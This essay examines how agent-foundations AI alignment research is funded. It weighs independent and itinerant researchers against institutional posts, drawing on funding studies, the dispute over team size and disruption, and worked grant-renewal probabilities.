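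When one funder changes its plans, it can therefore affect several groups at once. ARIA already lists Kosoy's project as closed. Having several funders offers some protection, but each has its own forms and deadlines, and a group of two has nobody to spare for fundraising.

The donor who gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 noticed that large AI safety funders were moving away from agent foundations. He helped run MATS, a bigger training programme, and thought PIBBSS supported unusual ideas that MATS was less suited to. But he also said he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would rather rely on experts. Such a funder has few experts to ask, and many of them are applying for the same money.

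Resolution's grant shows that money for theory exists. It came from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the *Shallow review*. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant its biggest so far in technical AI safety. The guaranteed part alone would pay for Kosoy's group for 270 years. The rest of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

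Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says a small part of the guaranteed money will go to good alignment research elsewhere and to shared community services. It doesn't mention agent foundations, but if even 1% of the guaranteed money went to the field, it would receive $1.08 million. That is at least a tenth of what the field seems to cost in a year, and possibly all of it.

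## Whether the field suits independent and wandering researchers

Many of the people funded to work on agent foundations have no permanent employer, and some of them think the field works best that way. An *independent researcher* chooses her own questions and lives on grants, savings or other work. A *wandering researcher* is an independent researcher who also has no fixed post and moves between hosts, places and subjects. Writers in the field often use the word "independent" but don't seem to use "wandering". They do praise breadth and travel, so one can build a case for wandering from what they say about both.

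Wentworth made the case for independence in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, published in 2021. He was 29, set his own agenda and expected to make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and the answer usually came within a month. His main argument, however, is that nobody has the right concepts for thinking about agency, so the field needs people who will propose new ones without being committed to the strategies of senior researchers and their organisations. Whether this favours working alone depends on what the research requires in tools, training, time, breadth and contact with other people.

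### Tools and time

An independent researcher in agent foundations can manage with paper, a computer and other people's proofs, because the methods are almost entirely mathematical, as Altair explained on LessWrong. She doesn't need an employer to provide a laboratory, as a biologist does, so a funder pays for little except her time.

Finding time may be the hard part of independent research. In *On Independent Research*, Rao (2019) gives up the label "independent researcher", which he had briefly used for himself. He argues that writers can sell to the public, but nearly all buyers of research are institutions, which seldom buy from individuals. He concludes that serious research takes either tenure or wealth, and cites Wolfram, Hawkins and Carmack, who all made money in business.

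Agent foundations is a partial exception, because a few philanthropic funders do pay individuals. Cheap tools make independence possible but don't guarantee it, since pure mathematics is just as cheap and most pure mathematicians still work at universities. The tools may also become expensive if proofs come to depend on the strongest language models.

### Training without a school

In an established science, students work under someone who knows which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Agent foundations is preparadigmatic, so its senior researchers have no settled answers to teach and may pass on their mistakes instead. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a 2023 discussion, one commenter worries that if everybody starts from the same few alignment problems, they will all think alike, and would prefer more people who are simply puzzled about agency.

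Supervisors also teach things that don't depend on a paradigm, such as how to check a proof or when to drop a question. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a programmer in Kagoshima, Japan, who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher with a bachelor's degree and no mentor. He started on projects and job applications straight away and moved from one area to another, so he never built on earlier experience. He studied the basics of machine learning three times. Looking back, he thought a mentor should have told him to spend a year or two just studying.

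His case shows that a beginner may not know what she is missing. It doesn't show that a mentor could teach someone what an agent is, because his projects were in machine learning, which has textbooks and courses. Wentworth was writing for people who already have the technical skills, which he thought probably meant a graduate-level education, with or without a doctorate. He never went to graduate school, but his undergraduate courses were much like a doctoral programme. The lack of a paradigm is therefore a fair reason to work independently, but only after an ordinary training in mathematics.

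### Slow results and short grants

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair expected even small results to take years, and based his timeline on a doctorate. After one year he had learned a lot but had no notable results, and he thought the second year might go the same way. By the end of the third he should have something fit for a paper, and by the end of the sixth he hoped for a substantial body of results, even if negative. A manager who wanted results every year might have stopped him after two. Altair had no such obligation, and could drop a task as soon as he decided it wasn't valuable.

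That freedom lasts only as long as the funding, and grants to individuals are often shorter than employment contracts. If a researcher lives on a yearly grant that her funder renews with probability 0.8, her chance of six unbroken years, which require five renewals, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For an even chance, each renewal would have to be about 87% likely.

| How she pays for six years | Chance of no interruption |
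|---|---|
| One-year grants | 33% |
| One-year grants, plus savings for one year | 74% |
| A three-year grant, renewed once | 80% |

With savings, she can survive one refusal and apply again the next year. The 74% assumes that the decisions are independent, so a refusal doesn't harm her next application. That is optimistic when a few funders pay for most of the field. A funder might also be stricter when deciding on three years at once, but even if that decision were as hard to pass as three yearly ones, her chance would be 0.8³, or 51%.

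Slow research needs long contracts, and an employer can offer those at least as well as a grant-maker can. The commenter who wanted more people puzzling about agency named Shannon, Darwin and Faraday as scientists whose open-ended curiosity came before their theories. Their examples support giving researchers security as well as freedom. Shannon worked at Bell Labs, Faraday worked at the Royal Institution, and Darwin had family money, so none of them lived from one small grant to the next.

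### Ideas from many subjects

Wentworth advises newcomers to use whatever combination of knowledge the rest of the field lacks. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. If an idea seems new but requires only programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone reads, someone has probably already had it.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) gives this some support. The researchers looked at how often teams' papers combine ideas from very different journals. Such combinations became more common as teams grew broader, levelled off at eight to ten members, and then became less common. The researchers suggest that distant ideas are more likely to be combined in a paper when a few people know both subjects than when the knowledge is spread over many.

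Someone who visits many subjects may learn none of them well enough. Altair would be inclined to learn all of mathematics first, but then he would never get to the research. He therefore studies a new field only after feeling several times that it would have helped him. He knew almost nothing about dynamical systems, the mathematics of how states change over time, until his questions about optimisation kept leading him there. The programmer in Kagoshima changed projects as well as subjects, and later wished he had stayed in one area.

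This is the best argument for wandering, but it supports only the kind in which a researcher keeps one question and looks for help with it in many places. The researcher could do most of that looking in a good library.

### Meeting people by travelling

The field has only a few dozen people, so a researcher can meet nearly all of them within a year or two. Short visits can also let her see inside organisations that don't employ her. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes two weeks at a theoretical group in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Mike Winer, a physicist, had invited the visitor. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names three shared workspaces, Constellation, Mox and LISA, and proposes opening more in other cities, partly to house independent researchers.

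The best evidence that meeting in person matters is *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), in which Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread over several cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one city, across all fields, periods and team sizes. Members of the dispersed teams mostly worked together on later, technical tasks and were less likely to conceive ideas or design the research together.

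Agent foundations consists largely of conceiving ideas, so the finding is relevant if it holds in this field. But teams may work remotely because their projects differ from those of local teams, and the study identifies breakthroughs by citation patterns, which is a disputable measure. It also compares teams with teams, so it doesn't predict how well a researcher would do working alone and travelling to see colleagues. If anything, it is a reason to move near a collaborator and stay there. A two-week visit is long enough to explain an idea and hear the obvious objections, but perhaps too short to develop it.

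### The costs

Paul Christiano funded the programmer in Kagoshima for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. After that, two funds refused him, including the main funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. He had settled on 5,000 dollars a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without a grant. Wentworth, who had more success, quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant a year later. He wrote in 2021 that the Long-Term Future Fund complained of having too few good projects to support.

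Visa rules are another obstacle. In *Can independent researchers get a sponsored visa for the US*, a Canadian alignment researcher wants to move to the United States or Britain for several years. Both countries have some special visas for Canadians, but these require a job. The researcher could live in London for two years without a job but would then need an employer to stay. The only suggestion so far had been to ask a university. Independence therefore makes it harder to wander, because governments often require an employer. Some virtual research institutes can act as a formal employer and administer grants, but that doesn't guarantee a visa.

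Working alone also takes discipline. Altair had no advisers or teammates when he wrote his agenda, so he kept a log of whether he was doing research, following the field, studying, talking to other researchers or writing up results. He could spend a few days at a time on one of these, and he checked the balance afterwards. He gave himself no credit for time spent thinking about how to work. Wentworth recommends a question that Richard Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch at Bell Labs. Hamming asked them what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. The questions were unwelcome, and he soon had to eat with other people. An independent researcher has to ask herself these questions, which makes it easier to settle for a comfortable answer.

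Wentworth and Altair no longer work alone. Two people prove little, but both had reasons to value independence and still chose company.

Useful criticism is hard to get at a distance. Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, and advises newcomers to write to these researchers and ask for comments. The programmer in Kagoshima missed knowing whether his work succeeded, as he had when he wrote software. With research, he always doubted that it was useful. He lived far from where researchers meet and didn't want to move, for family reasons. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp.

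People who work apart also repeat one another's work. Much of the knowledge about failed approaches is in informal posts and conversations, so newcomers have to read widely to avoid old mistakes. Researchers with new concepts must also spend a lot of time explaining them to people who use different ones. Wentworth regards this as part of the job, since a shared paradigm can't form without it, but it leaves less time for research.

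The hardest part is telling deep work from error. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who took part in the 2023 discussion, thinks that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years and are almost impossible for outsiders to judge. He adds that many people who claim such knowledge are mistaken, and some are frauds. Suppose ten projects in a hundred are valuable, and an assessor judges any project correctly 80% of the time. She will approve eight of the good ones and 18 of the others, so only 31% of the projects she approves will be valuable. If a second assessor with the same accuracy also has to approve them, the figure rises to 64%, but only if the two make independent mistakes, which isn't likely when they have read the same posts and know the same people.

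Universities face this problem too. Gietelink Oldenziel guesses that at least nine-tenths of academic work in science and mathematics is irrelevant or bad in some way. But an academic who makes a mistake probably has colleagues nearby who can point it out, and she usually keeps her salary.

### Evidence on long funding

Nobody seems to have compared independent researchers in agent foundations with employed ones. Economists and sociologists have studied how science is organised in general, and their most useful result here is about patience.

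In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) are shorter, pay for a specified project and are hard to renew after a failure. The Hughes scientists were already outstanding, so the economists compared them with NIH-funded winners of prizes for young scientists, weighted the two groups to make them similar, and measured how each scientist's output changed over time.

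The Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by about 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by about 96%. The Hughes scientists also published about 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. They seem to have taken bigger risks, which is desirable in people looking for the right concepts.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and the institute may have recognised promise that the weighting missed. The institute also gives its scientists prestige, generous funds and detailed criticism from leading researchers, so patience may explain only part of the gain. Above all, these scientists had university posts and laboratories. The study supports giving established people long, flexible funding, but it gives no reason to think that they would have done as well without a university.

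### Evidence on small teams

Advocates of small groups often cite a study by Wu and colleagues. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. To decide whether a paper opened a new direction, the researchers looked at how later papers cited it:

disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

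F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point and stop citing the work it built on.

In the 2017 version, which used slightly fewer works, solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Solo authors and small teams also built on older and less popular work, and waited longer for recognition. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' content.

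In UChicago News's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, James Evans, one of the three researchers, says funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. In The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*, John Walsh, a sociologist of science, explains that small teams take more chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake. The risk is smaller for the funder, but a researcher who lives on the grant is still risking her own career.

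The finding is now in doubt. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that it comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, four cite both the paper and one of its references, and ten cite only its references. The paper's score is (6 − 4)/20 = 0.1. Now suppose the paper had one more reference, and that three of those six papers also cite it, as do ten papers that hadn't counted before. The score becomes (3 − 7)/30, or about −0.13, although the paper's ideas are the same. Larger teams cite more references, so their scores tend to be lower for this reason alone.

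Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in solo-authored papers. Disruption then increased with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They also scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results. This measure better identified recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning work, and it also gave larger teams higher scores. The prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers.

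*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), an earlier defence, reports that small teams keep their advantage after accounting for the length of reference lists. Lin and colleagues say it can take a decade or more for others to see the value of small teams' work, so studies that count only five years of citations miss it. Huang and Xie's results over thirty years are hard to reconcile with this. But they admit that deleting references changes more than the length of the list, and prizes may reflect reputation as well as originality. The dispute isn't settled, so it would be unwise to base funding policy on the advantage of small teams.

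Even if Wu and colleagues are right, the pattern they found may not hold in agent foundations. Their data on papers came from journals, and the pattern was less consistent in computing and engineering, where researchers mostly publish at conferences. Much of agent foundations appears only on internet forums. They also found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer cautious proposals or because a team feels bound by the plan it was paid to carry out. A grant for agent foundations that required a fixed plan could have the same effect, and would take away the freedom that Altair valued.

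### Comparing the arrangements

A researcher who wants to choose her own question has options besides a yearly grant or a permanent job. The ratings below are rough, and funders and hosts vary.

| Arrangement | Freedom | Duration | Criticism | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grant | very high | often a year | little, unless she seeks it | one person's income |
| Mentored fellowship | moderate | weeks to a year | regular, from a mentor | a stipend and the mentor's time |
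| Visiting post or residency | high | weeks or months | frequent but brief | travel, housing and perhaps pay |
| Small institute | moderate to high | years, if its funding lasts | frequent, from like-minded people | salaries and administration |
| University post | high with tenure, less without | years or decades | from specialists | high, though teaching may pay for part |
| Prize | complete | until someone wins | strict, but only at the end | nothing without a winner |
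| Reverse MATS | shared with an academic | months or more | frequent, from outside the field | an assistant's pay |

Researchers can also keep an ordinary job. A software engineer who commented on the Kagoshima programmer's account treats alignment research as a hobby. He gave up on contributing around 2004 and came back in 2017, when he thought he had something to offer. A hobby doesn't depend on renewed funding, but six years of evenings may amount to only one or two years of full-time work.

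Fellowships are good for learning and for finding collaborators, but most end long before a slow project could succeed. Fellowships also differ in their aims. *Why I funded PIBBSS* described PIBBSS as mainly supporting basic research, some of it with a low chance of success, and about half of the technical research at MATS as applied.

Prizes are at the other extreme, since nobody pays entrants for their time or tells them how to work. Wentworth and Lorell's $500 offer for a proof about natural latents shows that a prize can draw newcomers to a problem. But researchers can't live on the chance of winning $500, and a prize requires an exactly stated question, which the field has few of.

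A university post offers the most security and the widest range of critics, if a university will hire someone for this work. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A researcher may have to spend years on more conventional problems before she gets tenure. Kosoy avoids this by doing her group's research for a doctorate.

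### Sending newcomers to established researchers

In the 2023 discussion, Matt MacDermott described an idea he and Gietelink Oldenziel had been considering, now called "Reverse MATS". In MATS, experienced alignment researchers guide newcomers. In the reverse version, a junior person who knows the alignment literature would work as a research assistant for an established academic in a subject such as information theory or complexity science. The two would look for a connection between the academic's methods and alignment, which might lead to a new line of research.

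This would address several of the drawbacks of independence. The junior person would get a mentor, a place to work and perhaps a formal job, and the field would get methods the academic had spent twenty years learning. The academic would get a warning about well-known mistakes. MacDermott's example was assuming that a trained system must have the goal its training rewarded, a mistake everyone in the field knows about but a brilliant outsider might make.

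The hard part is finding willing academics. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that ideas attract them more than money does, and that they need to see a problem their own methods could solve. MacDermott would start with people already interested in alignment, because he knew of no introduction that made a convincing case for the work to others. Nora Ammann, the third participant, wasn't sure that junior helpers mattered most. She put more weight on workshops and conferences where experienced people could encounter the problems directly. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency without connecting them to AI risk.

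An assistant has less freedom than someone with a personal grant, and the academic might steer the work back to her own subject. The role would therefore suit people at the start of their careers better than those who already have an unusual idea and the skills to pursue it.

### How long to wait before judging

A long personal grant may be the best arrangement for the person with the unusual idea, with money for visits and with a few critics who have agreed to read her work. But it is hard for the funder to decide who should get one. Suppose six people apply, each costs 50,000 dollars a year, and the funder wants about two of them to have six uninterrupted years.

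| Plan | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Pay all six for a year, then choose two for five more years | $800,000 |
| Review everyone each year and renew with probability 0.8 | about $1.1 million |
| Pay all six for three years, then choose two for three more | $1.2 million |

Choosing after one year is cheapest, but by Altair's estimate none of the six would have notable results by then, so the funder would be judging mostly by confidence and reputation. After three years the funder should have written work to judge. Waiting costs only about $100,000 more than yearly reviews, and the researchers don't have to spend the first two years worrying about their next application.
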